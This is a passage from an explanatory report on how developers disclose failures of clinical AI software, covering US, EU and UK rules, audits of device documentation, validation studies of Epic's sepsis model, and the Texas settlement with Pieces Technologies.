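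Developers are not legally required to follow the guidance's advice to show problems in the patient's data alongside the output. They can meet the law's fourth condition in another way.

The exemption rests on the idea that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will catch its mistakes. The evidence for this is weak. Jabbour and colleagues found no clear benefit from heatmaps when clinicians used a biased model, and the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. Reviewing the basis for a recommendation also can't reveal an error made before the data reached the software, such as a swapped blood tube.

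Manufacturers of software that does count as a device must give users adequate instructions and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. This reporting requirement is the closest US law comes to compulsory disclosure of individual failures, but it depends on someone recognising that the software was at fault, and a missed case of sepsis may look like an ordinary missed diagnosis.

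In January 2025, FDA also issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which recommends telling users about a model's inputs, performance and limitations and includes an example model card. Such guidance influences what manufacturers submit, but it would not bind them even in final form. The agency's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI has even less force. The agency is using it to collect views before settling on a policy, and it gives developers no new duties.

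### The European Union and the UK

The EU AI Act regulates systems according to risk. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it. This covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, because EU device law places such software above the lowest risk class. A sepsis model that depends on an FDA exemption would probably be high-risk in the EU, even if a doctor could review its reasoning.

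Developers of high-risk systems must provide the instructions for use described earlier, manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The Act also requires the data used to train and test a system to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

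That last duty addresses only part of the problem of bad data. A developer could train a model on carefully checked records and sell it to a hospital whose medication lists are years out of date. The hospital is responsible for making sure the data it feeds into the system is relevant, to the extent that it controls that data.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage of patients, and in August 2027 to regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are largely exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly.

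In December 2025 the European Commission separately proposed changes to device law that would stop most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. In the meantime, manufacturers must follow existing device law, which requires instructions that describe remaining risks and give warnings and limits on use.

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act and regulates medical AI mainly through device law. England's health service also has a clinical safety standard, DCB0129, that comes closer to failure disclosure than the US model cards did. It requires manufacturers of health software to keep a log of hazards, with their causes, possible harm and safeguards, and to give a safety report to the organisation that deploys the software. A second standard, DCB0160, requires that organisation to assess the risks of its own setup. The hazard in the insulin case, a hospital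 medicine missing from the GP record, would fit in the manufacturer's log, but the log is written for safety staff, so the doctor may never see it.

| Product | Who must disclose | To whom | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive tool supplied with certified US record software | Software developer | Users | From 31 December 2024 until 28 December 2026 |
| US decision-support software exempt from device law | Nobody under device law; the developer if a contract requires it | The hospital that signed the contract | Exemption since 2016; contract terms vary |
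| US software regulated as a medical device | Manufacturer | Users, and FDA for serious incidents | Now |
| EU medical device with high-risk AI | Manufacturer | Hospitals and other deployers | Device law now; AI Act duties from 2 August 2028 |
| EU emergency triage system listed as high-risk | Developer | Hospitals and other deployers | From 2 December 2027 |
| Health software for the NHS in England | Manufacturer | The organisation that deploys it | Now |

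## Do published claims hold up in use?

A law can require developers to publish performance figures, but their software may do worse in the hospitals that buy it. A well-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases when University of Michigan researchers tested it on their own patients. Clinicians can seldom tell in advance whether a claim will hold up, because developers often don't report how they tested the software or on whom.

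### What developers leave out

In 2021, Stanford researchers compared the documentation of 12 of Epic's prediction models with 15 sets of reporting guidelines, containing 220 recommendations in total. According to Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021), the documentation met barely 40% of them. It usually covered the basics, such as a model's purpose, training data and statistical methods. But only a third of the models had been tested in a setting other than the one that supplied their training data. Few had information on whether their performance changed over time, and almost none had an analysis that weighed early warnings against false alarms.

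Those documents predate the US model card requirement. Later audits mostly cover FDA-cleared devices, because the agency publishes a summary of the evidence for each one. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) used a shared codebook to record the contents of the summaries for 691 AI devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023.

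| Item | Summaries without it |
|---|---|
| Demographics of the people in the study | 95.5% |
| Potential risks to health | 93.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 93.8% |
| Results for separate groups of patients | 91.3% |
| Number of test sites | 81.6% |
| Specificity | 78.0% |
| Sensitivity | 76.0% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 71.8% |
| Sample size | 53.3% |
| Study design | 46.7% |

Some of these gaps are harmless. Software that sharpens a scan doesn't detect anything, so it has no sensitivity to report. A missing sample size is more serious, because readers need it to judge how much of a good result could be due to chance.

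The share of summaries with results for separate groups rose from 2.5% for devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% for later ones, but the share with a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Fewer than one in five of these had complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, and 15.5% of the summaries reported race or ethnicity.

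Evidence that a device helps patients is even rarer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* is based on a search of trial records and the medical literature for every AI device authorised by early December 2025. HealthDay reports that 2.5% of the devices were linked to a registered prospective trial and only three studies measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

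Developers may have evidence that they leave out of public summaries, and hospitals may receive fuller manuals, so these audits measure only what an outsider can check. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the available documentation of 14 healthcare AI products, and the results ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the possible points. The documentation described the inputs and outputs of all 14 products but gave the source of the training data for only five.

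Audits of model cards mostly cover general-purpose models on Hugging Face, a public repository. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined automatically generated records of what developers had documented and found that limitations and safety information were among the major gaps. Even among models whose developers had cited both a paper and a dataset, only 49% had technical limitations on record. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards more closely. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. The cards often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. These results may not apply to clinical model cards, which are harder to audit because US rules required developers to show them only to users of the software.

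### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Michigan researchers tested it on data from about 30,000 patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of two Houston emergency departments, lists the earlier results for hospital inpatients as a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, or about seven false alarms for every correct alert. Epic disputed the Michigan findings, according to Stanford HAI.

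*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests three reasons why Epic's own results for this model were better than those of outside researchers.

The first is the definition of sepsis. Epic's comparison used labels that were not based on clinical criteria. Outside researchers often use Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function at around the same time. Two definitions can select different patients and onset times, so the same scores can produce a different sensitivity.

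The second is timing, because the model used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis and the model raises an alert for 70 of them before the official time of onset, but in 40 of those cases the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. The sensitivity is 70% if every alert counts. It falls to 30% if only the alerts that came before the doctor's order count, and those are the only cases in which the model could have helped.

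Third, the population may differ. A model can learn patterns that hold for the patients and routines of the hospitals where Epic developed it, but not elsewhere.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different algorithm, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. For these figures, Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees, which a clinician could not have looked up.

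The researchers tested the new version at four US health systems, each of which had fine-tuned it. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
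| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's AUC figures held up well, and the second version beat the first at every site. The second version's AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

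But the AUC does not measure how many false alarms nurses have to answer. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet four out of five flagged patients there did not develop sepsis, partly because sepsis was rare. The thresholds also differed so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. An alert threshold of 35, which suited MetroHealth, would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases at Michigan.

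Epic advises hospitals to ignore its sepsis model's scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the rest, so it gave a usable early warning for only about 42% of all cases. A developer who reported a sensitivity of 60% without mentioning the exclusion would mislead doctors, especially those in the emergency department.

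The Sepsis-3 definition also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised. It counts an infection as suspected only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics, so these patients don't count as missed cases. A hospital most needs to know about these failures, and doctors would have to review charts to find them.

### One model, two results

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show how much the unit of analysis can change the result. They studied 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals that were running the second version of Epic's sepsis model without showing its scores to staff. The hospitals used the general model without local fine-tuning, and the researchers applied the alert threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

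| | One result per hospital stay | One result per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Alerts that were correct | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

The first method uses one score per stay, which for a patient with sepsis is the highest score in the eight hours before onset. Suppose the model raises five alerts for a patient on Monday and one on Wednesday, shortly before she develops sepsis. The first method counts one success and leaves out the Monday alerts, although a nurse would have had to respond to all six. The second method evaluates the scores hour by hour and counts the Monday alerts as false.

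Either AUC would accurately describe this model, but a developer has an obvious reason to advertise 0.86. The gap may be smaller elsewhere, since Wong and colleagues found per-prediction AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 at four sites, using a 12-hour window and fine-tuned models.

Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC per prediction fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alerts suppressed later ones that would have been useful. A hospital that wants to mute alerts should therefore test the model with muting switched on. Neither study measured whether the model improves patients' survival.

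### The Pieces Technologies case

Outside researchers could test Epic's claims because hospitals had the scores and the patients' later diagnoses. Claims about AI-written text are harder to test, since someone has to compare each text with its source. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is also 1 in 100,000.

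According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and the company said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, about 54 of those would contain a severe hallucination.

The Texas attorney general alleged that the hallucination rates stated by the AI company Pieces were probably inaccurate and may have broken the state's law on deceptive trade practices. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that his office announced a settlement on 18 September 2024. Pieces denied any violation. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the settlement.

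Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the settlement requires Pieces to explain clearly in its advertising what its metrics mean or have an independent auditor substantiate them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG* reports that the company also agreed to ensure hospital staff know how far to rely on its products. The agreement lasts five years, but Pieces can ask the state to end it after one.

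The settlement does not establish the true rate. Its most useful requirement is that the company define its metrics, because "severe" could mean an error that harmed a patient, one that might have, or one that a reviewer considered serious. But a definition alone is a weak remedy, because a company can explain exactly what it counts and still have checked too few summaries to support its figure.

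### Local testing and monitoring

A hospital can protect itself by testing a model on its own patients before relying on it, but many don't. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites one survey in which 47% of hospitals had not assessed accuracy and another in which 29% of hospitals that had adopted AI had not done so. When CHAI brought together 15 health systems, their leaders reported spending two weeks to two months evaluating a single product. Missing documentation and repeated requests to vendors took up much of that time.

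Even a good local test goes out of date as patients, equipment and habits change. A hospital can check for this drift by repeating the test regularly, but this is slow when the illness is uncommon. Suppose a hospital has 20 sepsis cases a month and its model normally catches 60% of them, or 12. If it catches only 9 one month, the model may have become worse, but a result that low would occur by chance about one month in eight. The hospital needs several months of data to tell the difference, and patients remain at risk in the meantime. Changes in the inputs, such as a sudden rise in blank lactate fields, show up much sooner, so a hospital should track those as well.

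Using the model can also distort its evaluation. An alert may prompt a doctor to take a culture and give antibiotics, which count toward the definition of sepsis and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues saw no change in sepsis rates when their sites switched versions, so this effect was probably small there. They note that the problem has no standard solution.

### User reports and recalls

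Clinicians can report failures to the hospital, the developer or the FDA, but only if they notice them. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that doctors may ignore a triage tool they find useless, in which case nobody would file a report.

The same researchers found 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 in the FDA's adverse event database, which collects the incident reports that manufacturers must file. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of them. Their manufacturers may report incidents more conscientiously, so this doesn't show that the products are worse than others. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

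The reports often lack the facts needed to investigate. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date. Two reports were classified as deaths even though, according to the reports, the patients' deaths had no known connection to the device.

A better form would still miss many AI failures because each report describes a single event. Suppose a device estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease, and she turns out not to have it. The estimate may not be wrong, since one in five such patients should not have the disease. If the device gives 100 patients the same estimate and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly miscalibrated, but no single case proves it. Babic and colleagues note that the database has no way to record such problems or a gradual loss of accuracy.

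Adverse event reports give little warning of the problems that lead to recalls. In the audit by Lin and colleagues, manufacturers had recalled 40 of the 691 devices, and 26 of those 40 had no adverse event report. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also searched safety notices from 18 European countries and found no report or notice for 22 of 43 recalled devices. The two studies cover many of the same devices, so they are not independent. Manufacturers may have found some of these problems through their own testing, which would be a good sign.

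Recalls are also a poor measure of how often AI makes mistakes. Some recalls had causes unrelated to AI, such as a weak battery or a noisy scanner, and 29 of the 43 devices combined software with hardware. Others are relevant here, including one for software that could bring up a different patient when a doctor compared scans. Ren and colleagues conclude that devices with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. They estimate a 39% higher rate, but the 95% interval runs from 16% lower to about 250% higher, so the link is uncertain.

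### When the input was wrong

Evidence that bad data caused a failure can disappear before anyone investigates. Suppose a laboratory files another patient's normal lactate result in a woman's record at 2 p.m. The sepsis model gives her a low score, and the laboratory corrects the mistake at 4 p.m. She develops sepsis that night. A reviewer who opens her record a week later sees the correct lactate, and if he reruns the model, it gives a high score. The developer can truthfully say the software worked as designed, and the hospital's record is now correct.

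The reviewer can solve this only if the hospital saved the model version, the alert threshold, and the inputs as they were at the time of the prediction, before any later corrections to the record. Mui and colleagues warned that hospitals may be unable to get some of this information when a vendor controls the tool.

FDA defines a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended, so a model that correctly processes a wrong lactate value has arguably not malfunctioned. But Babic and colleagues also found reports that attributed a person's error to a device. In one, listed as a malfunction, a man had used an expired test strip with his glucose monitor. In another, listed as an injury, a heart analysis missed a patient's disease, and the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst. Report counts can therefore overstate or understate how often the software is at fault. The reporting system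 also doesn't cover decision-support software that is exempt from device law.

### Keeping a disclosure true

A disclosure that was accurate at release can become false when the model changes. In August 2025, three years after Epic released the second version of its sepsis model, 95 organisations used that version and more than 100 still used the first. A document headed "Epic Sepsis Model" would be wrong for one of these groups unless it gave the version. The version number isn't enough once hospitals fine-tune the model. The copies at Michigan and MetroHealth, for example, are no longer the same. Each hospital's document should also state the date of local training, the alert threshold and the results of the latest local test.

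Developers rarely plan for such changes. In a review of 390 clinical models published in 2020 and 2021, described by CUNY SPH (2026), only 9% of the studies mentioned how the model would be updated. Of the devices FDA authorised in 2024, 16.7% had a reported plan for future modifications. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) proposes a model card that links each version to a record of its training data, settings and code, and includes an update policy. This would let a hospital check that the card describes the software it is running.

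Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell FDA every quarter about any substantial change in the training data or conditions of use. Quarterly reporting is reasonable for slow changes but too slow for dangerous failures. European device law offers a precedent for handling dangerous failures. Manufacturers must issue safety notices about corrective actions, and regulators publish them online. A notice about an AI failure should give the affected versions, the dates, and the trigger, so that a hospital can find patients who may already have received wrong advice.

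The developer should name a person who keeps the disclosure current, and the hospital should name one who receives notices, warns staff and can switch the system off. Otherwise, a warning may never reach the doctors.

### Trade secrets and legal risk

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information private. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*, which scored three medical AI tools, found that business constraints were one of the main obstacles to openness. A competitor could copy a product more easily with its code or a detailed description of its training data. But a list of the product's failures reveals much less. Outside researchers exposed the weaknesses of Epic's first model by comparing its scores with patients' diagnoses. A warning that the model missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan would not have helped anyone build a competing product.

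Fear of liability is a stronger reason not to publish. A lawyer could use a published failure as evidence that the developer knew its product was unsafe. Publishing a favourable figure is risky too, as Pieces learned, and Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World (2024). A company that publishes nothing avoids both risks. It also avoids looking worse than its competitors in the FDA's database, where a manufacturer that reports diligently can seem to have the most dangerous product.

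When developers don't document their systems clearly, the harm falls mainly on doctors and on patients, who usually have no say in which software the hospital buys. Developers may also lose sales. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European interview study, warns that without clear documentation, clinicians may refuse to use AI because they fear being held liable themselves.

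These interests can be partly separated. Developers could share code and detailed training data with hospitals or auditors in confidence, and publish known failures, test methods and results. Contracts should also leave hospitals free to share their own test results, because a failure that one hospital has already found may be harming patients at another. If only some developers disclose failures, they will look worse than competitors who stay silent, so all developers should have the same duty to disclose.
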